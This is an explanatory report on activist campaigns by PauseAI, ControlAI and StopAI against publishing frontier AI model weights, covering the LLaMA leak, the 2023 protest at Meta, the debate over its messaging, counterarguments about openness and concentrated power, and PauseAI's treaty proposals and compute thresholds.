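# Campaigns by PauseAI, ControlAI and StopAI against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

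## What releasing model weights means, and which groups want AI paused or stopped

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and sell access over the internet. Since 2023, several activist groups that want governments to pause or ban the development of the most capable AI have also objected to publishing weights, arguing that nobody can take back a published model. The best known are PauseAI, ControlAI and StopAI. They disagree about tactics, sometimes bitterly, and each treats weight release as secondary to the question of whether companies should build such models at all.

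### Open-weight and closed models

A language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It calculates each prediction from the input using numbers called weights, which set how much each part of the input counts. Training finds good values for the weights by running the model over enormous amounts of text. Meta reported in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it trained the largest version of its LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes a great deal of computing, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and most of the dispute stems from that difference.

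An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor its use, change the model or withdraw it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and may be open-weight or closed.

"Open source" means more than "open weights". In software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, has extended that standard to AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases that companies call open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Campaigners often say "open source" even when their concern is the release of weights.

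### What a developer gives up by publishing

Two OpenAI releases show the difference in practice. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could post a corrected file and stop offering the old one. The faulty version would then be harder to find, but copies already on other people's machines would not change.

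Monitoring fails for a similar reason. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut off an account. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends the developer nothing. Many closed services also use separate programs to filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but the person running the model can leave them out.

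Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can weaken or remove these built-in safeguards. Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can only make the process more laborious. The activists' case relies heavily on this claim.

Licences are a weak way to control how people use released weights. Meta's licence terms forbid military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody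 has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn that this doesn't prove the models are safe.

The same loss of control also makes open weights valuable, because researchers who do not work for the developer can take the model apart. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. They also count the spread of power away from a few companies as a benefit. They do not conclude that companies should stop publishing weights, but they set out 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to build safeguards that resist tampering and how to release a model in stages. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with tighter limits where the risk is higher. A reader can therefore accept all the activists' claims about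 irreversibility and still reject a ban.

How much is at stake depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues estimate the gap at 6 to 12 months. Özcan and colleagues cite an older estimate, from 2024 by the research group Epoch AI, of roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task. On either estimate, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model is likely to appear in a downloadable one within a year or two, unless the next developers to reach it decide not to release their weights or a government stops them.

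### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta said it would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta said it was sharing the weights because few researchers could afford to train or run very large models, which held back work on bias and false output.

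The restriction lasted about a week. Someone then posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The model was strong for its size and beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on all 20 test tasks.

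Both critics and supporters of open models found support in the leak. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) describes critics who held that open models make manipulation by bad actors more likely, and advocates of open research who expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards. Meta said it would continue its open research. The leak is ambiguous evidence against publishing weights, because Meta had not published them and a thief could leak a closed model's weights too. It did show that takedown requests do not bring a file back once strangers have it.

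In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, this time deliberately offering the weights to the general public, for commercial use as well as research. In September some activists protested at Meta's San Francisco office against "irreversible proliferation", their term for publishing weights that nobody can take back.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had put his job on hold because of his fears about AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its name came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) aims to halt the training of any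 system that surpasses GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, until such systems can be made safe and kept under democratic oversight. It wants a global treaty to achieve this.

PauseAI became a Dutch foundation with charitable tax status on 13 February 2024. Its *Legal Information* page lists donations, merchandise and grants as its funding sources, and Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the Future of Life Institute had become its largest single funder. PauseAI's board members are unpaid. The group recruits volunteers, trains them as advocates, gives them small grants and organises lawful protests. The largest protest by mid-2025 took place outside Google DeepMind's London office. Members dislike the label "anti-AI", and several describe themselves as technology enthusiasts who came to fear one branch of technology.

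PauseAI US is a separate organisation that Holly Elmore founded after the March 2023 letter and now leads. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare. Her fundraising post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* describes how the group first sought foundation money through Manifund, a charity whose tax-exempt status it could share. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) page lists a recommended grant of $200,000. The group lobbies members of Congress, holds demonstrations and presses for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. Its rule against volunteers breaking the law in its name led to the split that produced StopAI.

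### ControlAI

ControlAI is the most polished of the three groups, has the most staff, and holds no demonstrations. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that published open-weight language models. Andrea Miotti is ControlAI's founder and chief executive. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in Britain, a common form for nonprofits there, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category that lets a group lobby much more freely than a charity can. In the Bundestag lobby register, where groups that lobby the German parliament must disclose their finances, ControlAI lists donations as its main source of funding for 2025.

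ControlAI wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. Its staff draft bills, brief legislators, and produce videos and advertising; in 2023 they hired a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 100 British lawmakers support its campaign there. In a 2026 post, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the organisation says it has met lawmakers over 300 times. It estimates its chance of winning a ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, and at about 30% with $500 million. The post is an appeal for money, and one reader replied asking for a forecasting record that would justify these estimates.

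According to the post, ControlAI's public messages deal only with the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, because its staff think vaguer worries about AI lead to half-measures. This leaves the group little reason to campaign on weight release as a separate issue. It can oppose release as one route to superintelligence, but not with the more familiar arguments about scams, deepfakes and abuse imagery.

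### No AGI and StopAI

StopAI (also written Stop AI) grew out of "No AGI", which began as a social media hashtag. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work. Sam Kirchner, a spokesman for No AGI, organised a protest with PauseAI at OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 February 2024. He had met Guido Reichstadter, an activist with a long record of civil disobedience, through PauseAI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the two bonded over kinds of direct action that PauseAI did not allow. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Kirchner and Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024. A StopAI press release (2025) names Derek Allen as a third co-founder, but most press accounts leave him out.

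StopAI asks governments to ban AGI permanently, while PauseAI asks for a halt that could end once developers can show safety. In its written proposal, StopAI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization", and its demands include a ban on the "open-source proliferation" of large models. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one organiser explained that protesters would block the gate, accept arrest, and return on release until a court held them in custody. They hoped to be a "thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention while other communities acted to restrict the data and hardware that AI companies need.

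StopAI nearly broke up in November 2025. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to kill people at the company's offices. StopAI had by then warned the authorities about a senior member who, it said, had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. Its current leaders say that Kirchner and Reichstadter were no longer in the group before the end of 2025. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and joined StopAI's online forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

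The attack set off an argument about the language these groups use. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to group people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Weiss-Blatt's criticism is also relevant to the campaign over weights, where the word "irreversible" conveys the same urgency.

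### Demands, framing and traction

This report covers what these groups demanded on weight release, how they put it to the public, and what traction they gained. The evidence is uneven. The protest at Meta shows which arguments organisers chose and how people received them, but only on one occasion. Written proposals give the exact demands, but judging how hard anyone pressed them requires counting campaigns. Experiments can test whether safeguards survive publication of the weights, but not whether a ban would do more good than harm. Polls record what people answer when a pollster raises the subject, and research on protest gives some idea of what demonstrations can achieve in general. The decisions of companies and governments show what happened to the weights, but a decision that matches a group's demand may have had nothing to do with the group.

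## The September 2023 protest at Meta's San Francisco office

On Friday 29 September 2023, ten weeks after Meta published Llama 2, about 25 people gathered outside the company's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco and asked it to stop releasing model weights. Meta went on releasing them. The organiser had posted her message ten days before the protest, and people who shared most of her fears publicly criticised it in detail. Their comments, her replies and the press reports show which arguments the activists tried, which one they dropped, and what readers were told.

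### The call and its demands

Holly Elmore, now the head of PauseAI US, organised the protest. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from shortly before her February 2024 protest at OpenAI, she said she began working on AI in April 2023, after the open letter asking for a pause and polls showing strong public support for regulation. She had never run a protest before. PauseAI lists the event among its past protests, with the note "not officially PauseAI".

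Elmore (2023) announced the protest on 19 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk. *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* began by claiming that Meta's frontier models were "fundamentally unsafe", because anyone who has the weights can remove the safety measures. It asked Meta to take responsible release seriously before publishing more advanced models with more dangerous capabilities. Its message to the company was "Stop irreversible proliferation of model weights", "Take AI risks seriously" and "Take responsibility for harms caused by your AIs". The first version also accused Meta of exploiting the good name of open-source software, and cited the Open Source Initiative for the claim that "Llama models are not and have never been open source". People could sign up through Facebook, which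 Meta owns, and Elmore said in a footnote that she liked the irony.

In their press notice, published in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the protesters called on Meta to stop releasing weights because nobody can recall them once they are public. Elmore contrasted Meta with the other leading laboratories, which kept their weights private. She also criticized Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saying he was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI, even superhuman AI.

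Unlike the original call, the notice stated that Meta had published Llama 2 in two forms, one trained to refuse harmful requests and a base version with no such training. Anyone who wanted a model without safeguards could use the base version without removing anything. Elmore had not known about the base version when she wrote the call. A commenter on another forum pointed it out, and she promised to mention it.

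The notice also listed the harms: large-scale phishing, cyberattacks, the synthesis of dangerous chemicals and the planning of biological attacks. Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and director of the campaign group StakeOut.AI, instead spoke about harms that were already happening, such as non-consensual pornography and graphic violence. He expected Llama 2 and its successors to make fraud and propaganda easier.

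### The afternoon, the press and Meta

Elmore gave the figure of 25 protesters, but her interviewer remembered ten people with flyers. In the comments under *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, she had written that even twelve people or fewer would count as a success if the organisers learned from it and got media attention, since PauseAI had been in Wired and the Guardian with fewer than ten people at each protest. She put the cost at about $2,000, not counting her salary.

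Elmore scheduled the protest for 4 p.m. so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. One commenter asked whether any AI researchers worked in that building, and her reply did not resolve the question. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, recalled that when protesters once stood outside a firm where he worked, management suggested that staff leave by a side door, and he did. No account of the protest records how many Meta employees stopped to talk.

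The protest took place only in San Francisco. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, advertised no other city for 29 September in its newsletter, and PauseAI's list has no other event that day. The newsletter also advertised a separate round of protests on 21 October in San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels, The Hague and other places. Neither group mentions a counter-protest on 29 September.

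IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, reported on the protest the following week; beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces the opening of the magazine's article. DailyAI, a small trade site, also covered the protest. Elmore told The Inside View that journalists showed far more interest than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many already had things to say about Meta and used the protest as an occasion to say them. Her second protest, on 21 October, was about the British government's AI Safety Summit and drew less attention than she had hoped.

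She offered two explanations for the difference: the first protest was a novelty, and it had an obvious conflict, with activists on the pavement outside the company's office. Comparing the two events cannot show whether either explanation is right, because the events differed in date, target and message. The Meta protest does show that a couple of dozen people could get a specialist argument about weights into the trade press in 2023, but it gives no reason to think that weights, rather than Meta, drew the journalists.

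Neither DailyAI's story nor the part of Spectrum's report that beSpacific republished contains a response from Meta. The company had already addressed fears of misuse by publishing a Responsible Use Guide for developers with Llama 2. It had also defended the release by citing the cost of training and the energy that duplicate training would waste. New America's *Responsible Use* grants Meta's point about cost and energy, but notes that the guide relies heavily on the good behaviour of developers who build on the model. The guide does not answer the protesters' main objection, because someone who downloads the weights to do harm will ignore it.

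The protest failed to achieve its central demand. Meta kept publishing weights afterwards, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that it was doing so again in August 2026. The protest may have changed some minds inside the company, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

### "Irreversible proliferation" and "fundamentally unsafe"

"Proliferation" comes from nuclear policy, and Elmore probably intended the reference. In The Inside View she named nuclear non-proliferation under the United Nations as a model for the worldwide pause she wanted. A white paper on regulating frontier models already had a section on "the proliferation problem", and in July Howard (2023) objected to the term in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, noting that people who copy software normally speak of installing or sharing it.

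The comparison is apt in one way, in that the original owner of a weapon or a set of weights cannot supervise each new holder, so any control has to come before the transfer. This is truer of weights than of nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count the scarce material that bombs need but have nothing to count when weights are copied.

The comparison is misleading about use, because nuclear weapons have almost no harmless purpose, while most people who downloaded Llama 2 presumably wanted a chatbot or something to study. Calling the release "proliferation" assumes that the spread of the model is bad in itself, which is what the two sides disagree about.

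In the press notice, Elmore also called for AI to be regulated like "pharmaceuticals or airplanes", so that it is safe before release. This comparison points to a different policy. A regulator tests a drug and, if it passes, lets the company sell it. Under a similar system, Meta could publish weights once it had shown that they were safe enough, which is close to the tiered approach that Özcan and colleagues favour. But every release of weights is irreversible, so a demand to stop "irreversible proliferation" is a demand to stop publishing them altogether. The call to take "responsible release" seriously could mean either, so the slogans left it unclear whether Meta could still release a thoroughly tested model. A fair test for weights would also have to be stricter than the one for drugs, because regulators can withdraw a drug if a side effect turns up later but cannot recall published weights.

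The argument that the model is "fundamentally unsafe" is that Meta has published the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. This also assumes that the model can do serious harm without its safeguards, which is false for a weak model. The press notice listed harms to support that assumption, but some of its examples were stronger than others. Text models could already help write phishing emails in 2023, but help with a biological attack was a much larger claim. Park's example of non-consensual pornography fits image generators better than Llama 2, which produces text.

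### The argument under the announcement

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected on 20 September. He warned that protests are adversarial and can easily backfire, so organisers need to choose their words more carefully than they would elsewhere, but he did not ask Elmore to call off the protest. His comment scored 125 in the forum's voting, compared with 114 for Elmore's announcement.

He first objected to the phrase "fundamentally unsafe". Llama 2 was nowhere near as dangerous as the systems that most AI safety people fear, he wrote, and "current models are not dangerous yet" was already one of the main reasons people gave for ignoring AI safety. If activists called current models unsafe, the public would think the protest was about chatbots saying rude things. He suggested that Elmore protest against Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able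 to do, and not against past releases.

Elmore replied that current models were unsafe because of what people could already do with them, and later models because of what they would be capable of. Ngo thought this made things worse. He said her use of "unsafe" in two senses was a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm. He did not want to be arguing for serious safety laws in five or ten years while opponents listed earlier warnings that had proved wrong.

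Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, defended Elmore. He guessed that most of the public would not register the difference between "this company's models are unsafe" and "this company's policy on models is unsafe". They would take both to mean "this company's AI work is bad", which is enough to put pressure on a company. He thought precision mattered later, when somebody drafts a law or negotiates with the company. His animal welfare campaigns had won detailed policies with much vaguer protests. He also thought that journalists enjoyed criticising technology companies and had little interest in tripping up activists, and that activists were more likely to face a backlash if they ignored present harms.

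Johnston also argued that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about copyright or abuse imagery could support the same licensing rules, and he feared that AI safety was already splitting into factions. A commenter writing as "orthonormal" answered that polls showed many voters were open to the extinction argument, and that activists who hid it behind milder complaints might get laws that addressed those complaints but not extinction. ControlAI has since taken the commenter's view in its messaging.

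Other commenters thought Ngo was asking for something no movement had ever managed. One argued that alarmism had probably helped climate campaigners, even if it left much of the public with a distorted picture. By contrast, a commenter on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* held that any advocacy undermines careful thinking about uncertainty.

The press reports give a little evidence on who was right about wording. beSpacific shows that Spectrum's reporter described the protesters' target as Meta's policy of publicly releasing its models, which was the emphasis Ngo had asked for, and softened the charge to "potentially unsafe". DailyAI's story was less helpful to Elmore. It quoted her unqualified claim that Meta's models were fundamentally unsafe, left out her next sentence, which explained that anyone could strip out the safety measures, and resumed with her warning about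 more advanced models. The story didn't distort her words, but its readers got the alarming claim without the reason for it. This supports Ngo's advice to write a first sentence that can stand alone. In Elmore's favor, her call mentioned future models, and the quotation kept that part.

Ngo was also right that Llama 2 did not pose a catastrophic risk. At least one commenter who planned to attend agreed with him, and the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse, which Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, supports his view. Elmore was right that lesser harms were real, but it doesn't follow that one word should cover both kinds of harm. Nobody surveyed passers-by or readers, so Johnston's belief that the public ignores the distinction is an informed guess. It may well be true of people walking past a protest, but it was plainly untrue of the forum's members, whom Elmore needed as volunteers.

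The thread provides limited evidence about coalitions, and it does not quite match Johnston's prediction. Matthew Barnett planned to attend the protest although he was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development. He thought Llama was harmless for now, but he wanted to challenge the idea that making the original weights safe makes a model safe. He also believed that a single act of bioterrorism aided by a later model could wipe out all the gains from openness. Another commenter questioned whether a model trained on text could give a terrorist much practical help in a laboratory. Still, a call for a pause would have put Barnett off. He was attracted by the narrow demand about weights, and anger at present harms played no part. Greg Colbourn, who supported a worldwide moratorium, concluded that opposition to open-sourcing frontier AI could hold together a broader coalition.

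This narrow focus also had a drawback. A commenter writing as "Prometheus" complained that three companies were racing towards AGI while Meta lagged behind, and that Elmore had chosen Meta. A protest against releasing weights tends to make companies that keep theirs private look better by comparison, and these included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which PauseAI regards as among the most dangerous developers. But the complaint misses the reason for choosing Meta. If the worry is that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are released, the company that releases them is the right target even when its models are less capable than its competitors'.

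#### The line about open source

The line about open source was the worst received. Ngo called it "quite disingenuous" because it faulted Meta for being too closed, while the other demands faulted the company for being too open. Even Johnston thought the line argued in the wrong direction.

The line was accurate. Fortune (2023) reported that Llama 2's licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which shut out its largest rivals. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* explains that Meta's models also fail the Open Source Initiative's later definition for AI because Meta does not disclose the training data, and that Meta rejects the definition as too much of a yes-or-no test. Elmore included the line because, in her view, people approve of open source for its history in software, and Meta was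 using that approval for something different.

Ben West compared the complaint that Meta's models were not truly open source to objecting when a company falsely claims to be curing cancer. One can object to the false claim without wanting the company to take up cancer research. Byrnes replied that if Meta gave in and made its models truly open source, onlookers would think it had answered the complaint. If the protesters came back a week later to say that things were now worse, nobody would understand them. West found this persuasive. Protesters can test any demand this way, by asking whether they would be glad to see it met.

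On 27 September, two days before the protest, Elmore conceded that the point was perhaps too subtle for a protest ("I am learning!") and removed it from the announcement. The next day she wrote that the organisers had taken it out where they could. At the protest, according to DailyAI, one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". That slogan uses "open source" in Meta's sense, to describe what the protesters opposed, so it contradicted the line they had dropped.

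Elmore's next company protest, at OpenAI in February 2024, also led to arguments about accuracy. A critic accused her of misleading people about the company's work with the Pentagon. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she denied acting in bad faith but acknowledged a mistake.

### Openness, scrutiny and concentrated power

Spectrum contrasted the protest with the view that an open approach to AI is the only way to ensure trust. DailyAI's reporter added that closed models are black boxes whose users see only the inputs and outputs, and doubted that leaving the technology to a select few was a better alternative. These are two separate arguments, one about outside scrutiny, since people can look for faults in a model they can take apart, and one about power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had developed both in a July 2023 essay responding to the white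 paper on frontier regulation. Much of the essay also applies to Elmore's demand, though he was not responding to her.

Howard starts from the fact that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the whole model, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.

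Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will want the same access. Rich companies and governments can pay to train their own models, at a cost he put at around $100 million, and criminals can steal one through bribery or blackmail. Ordinary people can do neither, so the wealthy and the unscrupulous would hold the strongest technology and could become more powerful than any state. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses instead, and to require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

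He says openly that his argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If it stops short of enormous power, strict rules would merely be unnecessary and help a few established firms. The disaster he fears would happen only if AI became the most powerful technology in history, which the protesters also fear. He and the protesters disagree about who should hold such a technology, and whether wide access would help attackers or defenders more.

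Howard argues for outside scrutiny by pointing to computer security, where experts distrust systems that depend on secrecy. He cites researchers at Stanford and Princeton who told the American government that outside experts find weaknesses more easily in open models, and that dependence on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, EleutherAI's director, Biderman, similarly warned senators against a trend towards secrecy and privatisation. The protesters had no good answer to this, and neither their call nor their press notice explains how independent researchers would study the models if Meta closed them. They could have answered that a company can give chosen researchers access to weights without publishing them, as Meta had tried to do with the first LLaMA before it leaked.

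Howard and the protesters disagree most sharply over defence. He points out that most people are not criminals, and argues that the world's best security and biology researchers, given the strongest models, could find and counter threats faster than attackers could exploit them. Elmore replied in the press notice that new technology should not create "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI". This is more an objection than an argument, but ControlAI's Andrea Miotti supplied the reasoning the following year, when he answered Mark Zuckerberg's defence of openness in Time. He said that an attacker has to get lucky only once but a defender every time, and that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

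Miotti's point is strong for biology, where patients may die before anyone has a remedy. It is weaker for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker reaches it, though they still have to install the fix. Counting good people against bad therefore settles little unless we know the kind of attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by a writer who takes AI risk seriously, argues that if the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones, the closed models' developers will meet each danger first and can warn everybody else. The writer would therefore rather wait than spend political capital on a ban. That argument depends on the lead lasting and on somebody using the six months well.

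The objection about concentrated power is harder for the protesters to answer, though how hard depends on what else they want. If Meta had done as they asked and nothing else had changed, OpenAI, Google and Meta would all have kept their strongest models to themselves and continued building better ones, which is the outcome Howard warns about. Elmore's broader demand is a worldwide pause on training more advanced models, in private as well as in public, which would stop any company from pulling further ahead. But a pause would need a powerful authority to enforce it, and Howard argues that effective enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers, since volunteers could pool their machines to train a model. The objection about concentrated power would then apply to governments instead of companies.

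Publishing weights may also spread power less than its defenders think. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Meredith Whittaker calls open-source AI a false promise because a few firms in the United States and China own the infrastructure behind it. Someone who downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it, and only a handful of companies can afford to train its successor. If she is right, the protesters were asking the public to give up less than Howard claims. His worry still has some force, because a downloaded model keeps working when its developer raises prices, changes the terms or restricts what users may ask.

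Before the protest, Elmore told other commenters that the point about irreversible proliferation was harder to convey than she had expected, even to knowledgeable people. She thought a pause was a better message for a movement, because people could support it for different reasons and it would cover every kind of harm from AI. She planned to limit her next several events to that message.

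## What PauseAI and StopAI demand in writing

PauseAI's written policy centers on a pause, and its October 2024 proposal never uses the words "weights" or "open source". StopAI mentions the release of models in one line of a much longer list. It is still unclear what would happen to a model like Llama under these demands. A law can ban weight release explicitly, by naming it, or implicitly, by setting a condition that no open-weight model could meet, such as a duty to withdraw the model on request.

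### What PauseAI's clauses mean for open weights

PauseAI wants a treaty to create an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The October 2024 version of its proposal would require developers to get the agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters (weights). They would need approval again before deployment, after testers had tried to make the model misbehave.

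PauseAI proposes a stricter rule for general systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody could train one unless its safety could be guaranteed, which PauseAI accepts may never be possible. A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² weights, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the total measures the computing used in training. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

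The training rule applies before there are any weights to publish. It also treats Meta and OpenAI alike, which addresses the complaint that a campaign about weights makes companies that keep theirs private look good. But it covers only new training runs, and PauseAI has no clause about copies that people have already downloaded.

The deployment rule applies more directly to publishing weights. PauseAI wants governments to allow deployment only when a model has no dangerous capabilities. The proposal doesn't define deployment, but PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* describes it as the stage at which the developer shares the trained model with the public, which surely includes publishing weights.

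The test covers what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fail even if it refused to do so, whether its developer published the weights or kept them on a server. This avoids the problem that users can strip safeguards from an open-weight model. A developer could still publish a model that passed, so PauseAI's text is closer to the call for "responsible release" at the Meta protest than to the call to stop "irreversible proliferation" altogether.

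Fine-tuning complicates this, because people can add abilities to a model after it has passed. PauseAI suggests on the same page that a ceiling on training could include fine-tuning. If the approval rule also covered fine-tuning, anyone adapting a downloaded model of more than 1 billion weights at home would need a permit. Otherwise, the agency's control would end on the day of release. PauseAI has not said whether the approval rule would cover fine-tuning.

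PauseAI also addresses open-sourcing explicitly on the *4 Levels* page, where one example of regulation is to "disallow deployment and open-sourcing of models with dangerous capabilities". The page ranks regulation by how early it acts, with rules on users as the weakest, followed by rules on deployment, then training, then hardware and algorithms. The open-sourcing example belongs to the second-weakest level, and PauseAI concludes that neither of the two weakest levels offers much protection against extinction.

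Its reason is that a company forbidden to release a dangerous model still has the model. Staff could leak it, or it could cause an accident inside the laboratory. The 2023 leak of LLaMA supports this argument. If weights are hard to keep secret and impossible to recall once they are out, restricting their publication protects less than restricting their creation.

PauseAI also has a tactical reason for leaving weights out of its main demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged mix of policies and needs one clear demand. They add that PauseAI does not typically write policy and leaves most of that work to organisations such as ControlAI, which has a written plan. PauseAI's proposal therefore contains few definitions and is not a draft statute.

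PauseAI UK's main policy goal is the international group's proposal. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and a post on the discussion site LessWrong is titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Elmore's case against releasing weights, made for the Meta protest, is still the fullest written one from anyone in PauseAI US.

### How the proposal has changed

The February 2025 version, in which PauseAI asks for a "temporary pause", replaces the comparison with GPT-4 in the third condition with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so the threshold barely changed, but a regulator could now measure it. The limits of 10¹² weights and 10²⁵ FLOP stayed the same, as did the example of 1 billion parameters for approval.

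PauseAI's proposed route to the treaty changed more. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. By 2025 it had decided that the AI summits had produced nothing binding and that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to veto, so it asked for a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could block. Participation matters for weights because one country outside the treaty could supply downloads to everyone else.

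In September 2025 PauseAI removed "temporary" from its public statement because some people took the word as a prediction that the safety problem would be solved soon, but it said its position had not changed. In a March 2026 charter, PauseAI Global (2026) explains that it is not asking for a permanent stop, but for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. That condition is easier to meet than the proposal's guarantee of safety, because governments could agree on standards long before anyone could guarantee that a powerful system was safe. In that case, training could resume under the charter but not under the proposal.

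PauseAI's version dated 5 April 2026 calls the proposed body the AI Safety Agency. It also newly allows a sufficiently large coalition of countries to veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is safe, for example because they object to its instructions or the values instilled in it. Open weights would largely defeat this veto, because anyone who downloads a model can give it new instructions and train different values into it. The veto therefore comes close to an implied ban on publishing the weights of superhuman systems.

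### Three models against the thresholds

The thresholds give different results for models that people can download today. Developers do not always publish their training FLOP, but a common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

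Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. For that model the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reported.

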